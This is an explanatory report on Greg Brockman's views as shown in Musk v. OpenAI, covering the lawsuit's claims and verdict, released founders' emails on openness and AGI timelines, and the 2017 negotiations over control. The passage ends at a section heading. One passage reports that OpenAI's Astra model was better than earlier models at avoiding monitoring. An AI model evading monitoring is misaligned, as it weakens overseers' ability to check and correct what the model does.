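# Greg Brockman's views as shown in the Musk v. OpenAI case and its released emails

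## Musk's case against Brockman and how it ended

Greg Brockman, a software engineer and former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and is now its president. Between 2015 and 2018, when OpenAI was a small research charity, he wrote emails, text messages and private journal entries about its purpose, how it should pay for its work and who should run it. The public can read many of them because Elon Musk, a fellow co-founder, sued him. Musk accused Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of turning a charity into a business and growing rich from it. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, and no court has decided whether the accusation was true.

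### The people and the company

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman at the start and was one of its main early donors. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder, led its scientific work. Shivon Zilis, who has children with Musk, acted as his liaison to OpenAI and sat on its board for a time. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* records that she was one of his co-plaintiffs by the time of the verdict.

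OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) quoted its original certificate of incorporation, which said the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". An April 2020 amendment replaced "open source" with "distribute". The founding announcement cited $1 billion in commitments, but actual donations between 2016 and 2020 came to about $133.2 million. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million.

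In 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company but couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk left the board on 21 February 2018. The following year OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that limited returns to investors and staff, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and another $10 billion in 2023.

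A second restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and holds about 26%. Microsoft has 27%, and other investors and employees have the remaining 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

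### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, one day before a hearing on the defendants' argument that it stated no valid claim. On 5 August he sued again in federal court, and his 83-page complaint (Musk, 2024) named Brockman as an individual defendant. After two amendments, the complaint contained 26 claims.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed thirteen of the claims, including breach of an express contract, false advertising and racketeering. Some sought money for the OpenAI nonprofit instead of for Musk, and she held that he had no standing to sue on its behalf. Five claims went forward to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, and Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal that way. Musk dropped one of the five, breach of an implied contract, in October 2025. The other four all applied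 to Brockman personally.

| Claim | What Musk had to show | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The defendants made a false statement and he reasonably relied on it | Musk dropped it before trial |
| Constructive fraud | People who owed him a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, misled him | Musk dropped it before trial |
| Breach of charitable trust | Donors gave assets for a specific charitable purpose and the defendants used them for something else | Jury found it out of time |
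| Unjust enrichment | The defendants gained at his expense in a way the law should reverse | Jury found it out of time |

Musk dropped the two fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. This mattered a good deal for Brockman because jurors no longer had to decide whether Musk's co-founders had deliberately lied to him in 2017, as he alleged. Musk's lawyers still used the journal to attack Brockman's honesty.

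The charitable trust claim had a weakness unrelated to Brockman's conduct. Musk gave his cash to two donor-advised funds and a fiscal sponsor, not directly to OpenAI. A donor-advised fund gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and leaves him only the right to advise on where the money goes. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes in donations for a project with no tax exemption of its own. OpenAI argued that Musk surrendered any legal interest in the money when he made these donations, and that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust for a donor to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers had treated Musk's standing as sufficient at an early stage, and the claim survived to trial.

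In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no factual dispute needs a jury. The judge refused in January 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the two sides had offered different chronologies, and that under Musk's, the charitable trust claim would have met the legal deadline. A jury had to choose between them.

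### What Musk wanted from Brockman

Musk's demands changed three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he had told the court that he wanted disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains, under which the OpenAI nonprofit would have paid him more than $100 billion. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, reached the figure by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion of that share he credited to Musk's contributions. The calculation did not cover Brockman's own gains. In a filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) quoted Wazzan's deposition, in which he acknowledged that the nonprofit was the only OpenAI defendant whose wrongful profits he had analysed. OpenAI had already objected on this ground to putting Brockman and Altman on the verdict form.

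On 7 April Musk filed a new list of requested remedies. He now wanted all "ill-gotten gains", including Microsoft's, to go to the nonprofit. He asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, to remove both Altman and Brockman as officers, and to undo the October 2025 restructuring. He also wanted ongoing court supervision of OpenAI's product releases and fundraising.

OpenAI called this an ambush. It pointed out that California law lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general sue to remove a director of a charity. That argument applies better to Altman than to Brockman, whom Musk wanted removed as an officer. The stronger objection in Brockman's case was that Musk had never asked for his removal before and had developed no evidence to support it. Gonzalez Rogers would have decided the matter in any event, because she had split the trial into liability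 and remedies phases and kept the second for herself.

A figure for Brockman's gains did emerge at the trial. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

### The two accounts

Musk summarized his case as "it's not OK to steal a charity". He told the jury that he had helped found a charity and given it his time, money and reputation, but left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. He said Altman and Brockman then turned donated money into a business worth $800 billion, and that the 2023 Microsoft investment completed the change by removing the caps on profit. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, acknowledged that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the company, but compared the arrangement to a museum shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

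Altman and Brockman answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that building AGI needed more capital than donors would give. They said Musk demanded control, stopped his funding when they refused, tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla and then abandoned it, expecting it to fail. They argued that he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In closing, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

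Musk's complaint about equity is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if he objects to any for-profit, he has little reason to complain about his share of one. OpenAI's account also overlooks that Brockman could have betrayed the purpose for which donors gave, even if Musk wanted control for himself and sued to hurt a rival.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Jury selection began on 27 April, and the liability phase closed on 14 May. The nine jurors were advisory, so their verdict would guide the judge but not bind her. They began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and finished in less than two hours. Gonzalez Rogers opened the remedies phase while they deliberated, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell the judge that the jury was done.

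The verdict form had eight questions. The first ones concerned the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) had noted beforehand that the answers could make the rest unnecessary. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline on both claims against Brockman, so they skipped the remaining questions, as the form instructed. These included whether Brockman had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched himself, whether Microsoft had helped, and whether Musk's own conduct should have counted against him.

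Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. (MLex's summary gives August 2021 for both, which matches only the three-year limit.) If Musk knew of the alleged wrong before those dates, or should have known, he was too late. OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it set up the capped-profit company and Altman sent Musk the draft announcement. Musk said he realised only in 2022, when he learned of a $20 billion valuation, that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business. He also said the breach was not complete until the Microsoft deal of 2023.

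Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying there was a "substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

Both sides then claimed more than the jury had found. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk dismissed it as a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, and wrote that Altman and Brockman had beyond question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". The finding damages Musk's testimony about what he knew and when. It does not settle whether Brockman did anything wrong, because a claim can be filed too late whether or not it has merit.

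### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time there, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and the date on which Musk knew enough to sue is such a finding. Because the jury was advisory, its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, as law professor Shari Diamond put it in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so an appeal has to challenge the judge's own decision.

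In late May, Musk's team was preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. Six months later, the defeat was still the last reported result. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of 26 November that draws on Reuters, recounts the May verdict and mentions no ruling on appeal. It is mainly about a different case, in which two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear that case in March 2027.

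### How Brockman's papers became public

Brockman's writings came out in five batches over about two years, and nearly all of them came through someone who was arguing for a side.

1. **March 2024.** Five days after the state suit, OpenAI published a post, "OpenAI and Elon Musk", with a handful of emails. Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and two other co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, signed it, so Brockman had a say in this selection himself.
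2. **November 2024.** Musk's lawyers attached a much larger set of founders' emails to their court filings. They chose what supported the claim that OpenAI had made promises and broken them.
3. **December 2024.** OpenAI replied with a second post, again of its own choosing, to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit in 2017.
4. **January 2026.** Extracts from the journal became public through the summary judgment papers. Musk's lawyers had picked the passages, from notes that Brockman had written for himself.
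5. **April and May 2026.** The court released trial exhibits, among them founding emails from 2015. Both sides had put documents forward, and Brockman answered questions about his own under oath.

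## What Brockman wrote about openness, safety and how soon AGI would come

### The March 2024 post

Brockman and four co-signatories at OpenAI made four claims in their 5 March 2024 post, "OpenAI and Elon Musk" (OpenAI, 2024). Emails released since then support most of what they wrote, though some of their wording was loose.

According to Brockman and his cofounders, he and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 the founders concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Musk's email to Brockman about the $1 billion, dated 22 November 2015, matches this account.

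The signatories next wrote that Musk had agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit company, then left when he could get neither control of it nor a merger with Tesla. They also wrote, less exactly, that Musk put OpenAI's probability of success at 0 when he left in early 2018. The email with this figure dates from ten months later, and in it Musk put the chance of staying relevant at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources".

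Third, the signatories claimed that OpenAI serves its mission by making useful tools widely available. They pointed to the free version of ChatGPT and to projects such as Albania's use of OpenAI's software to speed up its entry into the European Union. Openness in this sense means that anyone may use the system, though outsiders can't inspect it or build their own copy.

They wrote that Musk had understood all along that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Their evidence was an email that Sutskever wrote and Brockman received.

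### What "Open" meant

In an exchange on 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was not a cure-all for safety and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the warning to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange.

Sutskever replied within the hour. He explained that the worry was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too quickly for people to correct mistakes. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied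 "Yup" five minutes later.

The post's main text ends the quotation there with an ellipsis. In the rest of the sentence, which was in brackets, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI left those words in the email it attached. sdan (2024), a GitHub user, copied the attachments the next day, and the copy includes the whole sentence. A reader of the post alone, however, would have missed that Sutskever wanted full sharing for the time being. The words omitted from the post help Musk on that point, but they are also awkward for him because Sutskever's stated reason was hiring, and Musk agreed without objecting to it.

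### Brockman's own position

Brockman had also connected openness with hiring. On 22 November 2015 he sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement and said it mattered most that the message appeal to researchers, or at least to those OpenAI wanted to hire. He hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely", and to shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. He thought this was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution.

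Musk liked the draft but wanted it to appeal more to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". His request suggests that Brockman and Altman were not alone in aiming the idealistic language at the public.

The announcement was published on 11 December 2015 under the names of Brockman and Sutskever. In it, OpenAI (2015) promised that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. It made no exception for dangerous technology. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might compromise humanity's safety, but the announcement did not mention this plan.

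In March 2016, a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman sent Musk his proposed answer. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In every case, he wrote, OpenAI would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", and those benefits should go to the world rather than to one institution.

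The fact-checker had also asked whether putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was the best protection against a malicious AI. Brockman found the idea appealing because many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check. But he did not claim to have all the answers, and said OpenAI should be free to act on whatever it learned. Musk replied "Sounds good" to both answers.

This email is better evidence of Brockman's views than the Sutskever email that he and his co-signatories chose in 2024. It shows that he held the "less open later" position three months after the launch, eight years before he needed it in a lawsuit. It also promises to give away all the benefits, which is harder to defend than a promise to publish code. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, the first investors could receive up to 100 times their money. A company can still give the public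 a great deal on those terms, but not all the benefits.

### What donors and the public could expect

In his first suit, Musk argued that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had undermined its mission of creating open-source technology free from corporate priorities (Metz, 2024). OpenAI's public statements give his argument some support. In its tax filing for 2016, OpenAI wrote "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026) reports in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI dropped this line in 2018, and notes that the tax authority can use such statements to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

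In his opening statement at trial, Savitt argued for OpenAI that no record existed of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The emails support this as far as Musk is concerned, because he accepted limits on openness in writing at least four times. In June 2015, Altman proposed a continuing discussion of what to open-source and what to hold back, and Musk wrote "Agree on all". In 2016, he replied "Yup" to Sutskever and "Sounds good" to Brockman. In April 2018, after leaving the board, he read a draft of the charter and answered "Sounds fine".

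In that charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published in the future. It promised to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

Musk's consent does not determine what other people could expect. Donors who gave more than $90 million and researchers who took lower pay to join did not receive his private correspondence. They had the announcement, the tax filings and OpenAI's website. An early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, comes closest to a usable rule. On it, OpenAI said it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technology on safety grounds.

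Brockman's testimony about why OpenAI kept things private is less helpful to his side. He had proposed that OpenAI train software to play the video game Dota 2. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) reported him as saying that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was working on something similar with another game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to the decision not to open-source the technology. This is a competitive reason, not the danger to the public that Brockman had described to Wired. Whether it amounts to private benefit is debatable, since a charity may believe that staying ahead serves its mission.

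Musk is poorly placed to object to competitive secrecy. On 1 February 2018 he forwarded an email by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, and commented that Karpathy was "exactly right". Karpathy had argued that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, continuing to do research in the open might only help Google "for free". Musk was mainly endorsing the email's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, but he didn't object to its reasoning about openness. The 2024 signatories attached this email to their post and used only the part about Tesla.

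### The email of 31 January 2018

Karpathy's message was part of an argument that had begun the previous afternoon, when he sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google was far ahead with 83. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Brockman replied that night with a long account of what OpenAI should do. He wanted to keep Musk as a donor, so he may have sounded more confident than he was.

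He agreed that OpenAI had to change course and proposed that over three years it build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the field. His preferred technical approach was self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. At the trial he said the Dota work had made computing power seem so important because each week the team doubled the number of processor cores and the program became twice as good.

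He then turned to OpenAI's reputation. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and he listed four ways to keep it:

- OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because AI would shake up society and "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity".
- It should put more effort into safety and control, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".
- It should give governments policy advice they could trust.
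- Researchers should see it as a place that provides a public good and keeps others "honest and open" by example.

Musk had used the phrase "moral high ground" himself. According to notes of a September 2017 call, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, he told Brockman that they had to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation and "not lose moral high ground". Brockman was therefore partly repeating Musk's own words to him. Brockman still used the phrase in 2026, when he testified that the nonprofit mission had given OpenAI the moral high ground over competitors, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

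For Musk, Brockman's line about remaining a nonprofit is written evidence that Brockman was still offering him a charity four months after the talks about a for-profit had collapsed. Brockman's private journal makes the line look worse, because it records a preference for a B-corp. But "try our best" is not a guarantee, and the same email gave Musk a fairly clear warning that investors might be involved. In it, Brockman reported an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments", and said Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering.

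In the email, Brockman explained why OpenAI had few conference papers by writing "We don't encourage paper writing", a remark neither side made much of. Two years earlier, he had put his name to an announcement that researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish. Papers are only one way of publishing, and he still wanted OpenAI to be an example of openness, but its practice had moved away from the announcement before the charter mentioned any change.

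Brockman was firmer about racing. He wrote that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. He meant that losing to a competitor was better than destroying the world in a close race to build AGI. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's charter made a version of this a commitment. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, typically with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The charter also declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, much as Brockman had put it to Musk. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* points out that this phrase is missing from the principles Altman published in April 2026.

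Brockman has kept the charter's general idea. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he and Altman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The charter committed OpenAI to step aside for a suitable rival, whereas the essay asks all the leading laboratories to accept shared limits. It is uncertain how much of the essay is Brockman's own view. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had said that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI was a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

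### How the forecasts turned out

The January 2018 email mixes predictions with plans that depended on money.

| What Brockman wrote | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI "can really happen" within ten years | January 2028 | Still open, and looking much stronger than in 2018 |
| OpenAI on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" | January 2021 | Wrong |
| Custom AI hardware | January 2021 | Years late |
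| 100 staff | End of 2018 | About right |
| 300 staff, then 900 | End of 2019 and end of 2020 | Very probably missed |

OpenAI met its first staffing target. Its new company had around 100 employees, according to a draft announcement from March 2019. To reach 900 by the end of 2020, it would have had to grow ninefold in 21 months. OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, but still could not ship it in volume in September 2026.

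Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI was possible within ten years, but he did not say that it would arrive by then. He gave no date in public either. In the 2015 announcement, he and Sutskever called human-level AI hard to predict, and in March 2019 they wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that it was "hard to know how far away it is".

He now thinks AGI is close or already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said people might eventually see it as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said "we're into the AGI era now" and expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to meet most people's definition. He admitted that the founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise,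 and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He was promoting a product, and most people's threshold for AGI may be lower than the one in the charter. Even so, the 2018 suggestion that AGI might arrive within ten years, which many would have dismissed then, looks like a good call with more than a year still to go.

Brockman's own statements show that the safety forecast was wrong. He called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model yet", meaning the one that best follows human intentions, but he also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development" and that there was "a lot of progress to be made". He claimed only "line of sight" to a solution for monitorability, the ability to check what a model is thinking and doing. Axios reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring.

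In 2018 Brockman thought the safety problem would be largely solved by 2021, years before the latest date he expected for AGI. The planned order, safety before AGI, matters more here than the missed date. In 2019 he and Sutskever explained that powerful systems are hard to change once they are in use, so people should deal with AGI's risks "before it is created". By his own account in 2026, the AGI era has begun with that work unfinished.

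## What Brockman wanted in 2017 on structure and control

Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that Altman had proposed the nonprofit form. Musk had doubts before the launch, and wrote to Altman in November 2015 that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company. So when computing costs gave the founders a reason to reconsider the nonprofit form in 2017, neither Musk nor Brockman had his own proposal to defend.

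### The cost of computing

Sutskever made the technical case, after changing his own mind about computing. In February 2016 he had told Musk that big computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. On 12 June 2017 he sent Musk and Brockman an update in which he put computing first. OpenAI (2024) published the update in December 2024, in its second post about the dispute.

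In the update, Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. In the past, a larger cluster let a laboratory run more experiments at once but couldn't make a large one finish sooner, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of processors and run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times bigger. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs, the graphics chips used to train AI models, within two months.

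He put prices on this a month later, in an email of 12 July headed "The business of building AGI":

- OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million to buy them and $5–6 million to run them over the next year.
- Spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially each year, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of it.
- Staff should grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020.
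- OpenAI should try to get exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a hardware start-up, which could put it far ahead of its competitors.

These figures support the case for a for-profit only in the long run. A charity with donors like Musk could find $18 million for a year's computing. In his private notes from that November, Brockman put the most OpenAI could need for 2018 at $150 million, and added that more money wouldn't make it move faster at that point. The founders were right that costs would be enormous some years later, and if anything they guessed low, since Microsoft alone had put in more than $10 billion by 2023.

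### The three-stage plan

Brockman met Musk on 13 July and texted Zilis about it that evening. He and Musk had discussed a merger with Cerebras and then OpenAI's structure. Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which he didn't list.

This text is good evidence for OpenAI's side because Brockman was writing to Musk's liaison, years before any lawsuit, and would have gained nothing by misreporting what Musk had just said. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes another update that Sutskever sent Musk a week later, in which he listed "Designing the for-profit structure" under upcoming work.

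On 21 July Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied "100% agreed" and set out a path with three stages:

1. A nonprofit doing AI research, through the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018.
3. A government project, with "when: ??" in place of a date.

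The second stage weakens any claim that Musk learned of a for-profit only later. The third has had less attention, and it complicates the view that Brockman simply wanted to own part of a valuable company. He apparently expected that a private business would eventually have to hand the work over to the government, or at least share it. But this was one line in a reply to an article about China, and the idea appears in neither Musk's board plan nor the founders' September answer to it.

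On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. That night Musk wrote, "This is the triggering event." The founders then began to negotiate.

### What Brockman asked for in August

Brockman asked Zilis to talk some things through over the last weekend of August, and Sutskever joined them. Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk her summary of the rambling conversation, arranged as seven open questions. She made clear that she wasn't advocating any of it.

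Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. They could accept Musk being in charge for the first two or three years, as long as power was guaranteed to be shared afterwards, whatever happened to them or to Altman. They also asked whether everyone else acting together could overrule him in an extreme case.

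They would accept Musk having more control if he put in more time, or less of both, but not more control with less time, because they feared he would make decisions without knowing enough. Zilis thought they would be satisfied if he put in 5–10 hours a week in return for near-full control.

On equity, Zilis described Brockman as "still instinctually anchored on equal split". She disagreed with him but found him willing to hear arguments. Equal shares would have been a remarkable result for Brockman. According to his own notes, Musk complained that autumn that he had supplied 70% of the cash. Zilis suggested a compromise in which Brockman and Sutskever would each get somewhat more than a tenth of Musk's stake.

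Musk answered her in seven minutes. "This is very annoying," he wrote, and told her to encourage them to go and start a company.

Brockman told the jury about a meeting from around this time. Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, and Brockman thought he was trying to butter them up while he and Altman competed for their support, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a present for Musk. The mood soured when the others refused to give Musk full control. In what appears to be the same episode, Musk stormed out, and Brockman testified, "I actually thought he was going to hit me", as The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reported. If Brockman remembers the meeting correctly, they all got over it quickly. By mid-September Musk wrote that he had "a really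 good feeling about this", and his co-founders were close to signing.

### Musk's terms

Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity. The figure comes from text messages between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September, but the two published copies differ on who wrote which messages. OpenAI attributes the remark about Musk's equity to Zilis, while the email archive attributes it to Brockman. OpenAI is probably right, because the same writer refers to "your overrule provision", and the overrule was Brockman and Sutskever's idea. If so, Brockman saw that board seats mattered more than shares, since he asked what power a percentage of the shares would carry if the board held all the power.

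Musk told them he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, according to OpenAI's posts. When they raised succession, he spoke of his children controlling AGI. Altman testified to much the same and said he "didn't feel comfortable with that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. All of this comes from Musk's opponents, though his board plan is in his own words.

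Musk sent the plan to Sutskever and copied Brockman on 13 September. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. The first investors, among whom Musk would have a "supermajority", would appoint "four (not three)", giving their appointees a majority instead of a tie. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or, more probably, 16.

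| Directors on the board | Musk's four seats as a share | Votes needed to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Musk's proposed rule for adding directors would have let him keep control of the board. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Brockman and his two colleagues could also block appointments, but that would only have kept the board at seven, where Musk's four directors were a majority. He would lose that majority when an eighth director joined, and the others could outvote him once there were nine, but his appointees could block both additions.

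Musk did say he didn't expect to fill his four seats at once. If he had taken only one, he would have been one of four directors and couldn't have blocked the others alone. But he could have filled the other three whenever he liked. He also thought that boards of sensible people almost never have a close vote. He may well have meant to let his share fall to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level, but the plan didn't oblige him to. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee with a time limit, and Musk only told them what he expected to happen.

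On a call that month, Musk said he would not shut down the nonprofit and that it should "still exist in some form". Sutskever preferred a new company bound to the mission over an ordinary company alongside the charity, and Musk agreed. Meanwhile the legal work went ahead, and on 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

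### "Honest Thoughts"

Five days later Brockman and Sutskever backed out in an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts", which Sutskever sent and both signed. It repeatedly uses the phrase "Greg and I", so Sutskever probably wrote most of it. That makes it better evidence of what Brockman was willing to sign than of how he would have worded it himself.

They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. When he told them that their power lay in being able to leave, they replied that this would stop being true once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter much more than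 any individual. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

Brockman and Sutskever were also blunt with Altman. They wrote that they didn't understand why the CEO title was so important to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with acting as a counterbalance to Musk, which they admitted they were bad at. Altman had "stood his ground" on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question.

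They also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they hadn't pressed Musk on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They had not spoken their "full truth", partly because they feared losing him as a partner. In the same email, they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that was what it took to work with him.

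In the main text of its December 2024 post, OpenAI quoted only the passages about Musk and left the rest in the attached email, much as it had with Sutskever's words on openness nine months earlier. The full email is less flattering to Brockman but more believable, because people inventing a principle to hide a quarrel over money would be unlikely to admit that money had kept them quiet.

It also makes his later account look too simple. He and Altman appeared on *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), an episode of the Core Memory podcast released six days before jury selection. Brockman said that Musk had demanded absolute control and "that was the thing that caused us to say no", as quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*. The newsletter presents this as new, but OpenAI had said the same since 2024. Brockman's account is true but incomplete.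 He had known about the demand for weeks, and on 19 September he was still considering his final commitment.

### Musk's reply and the assurance

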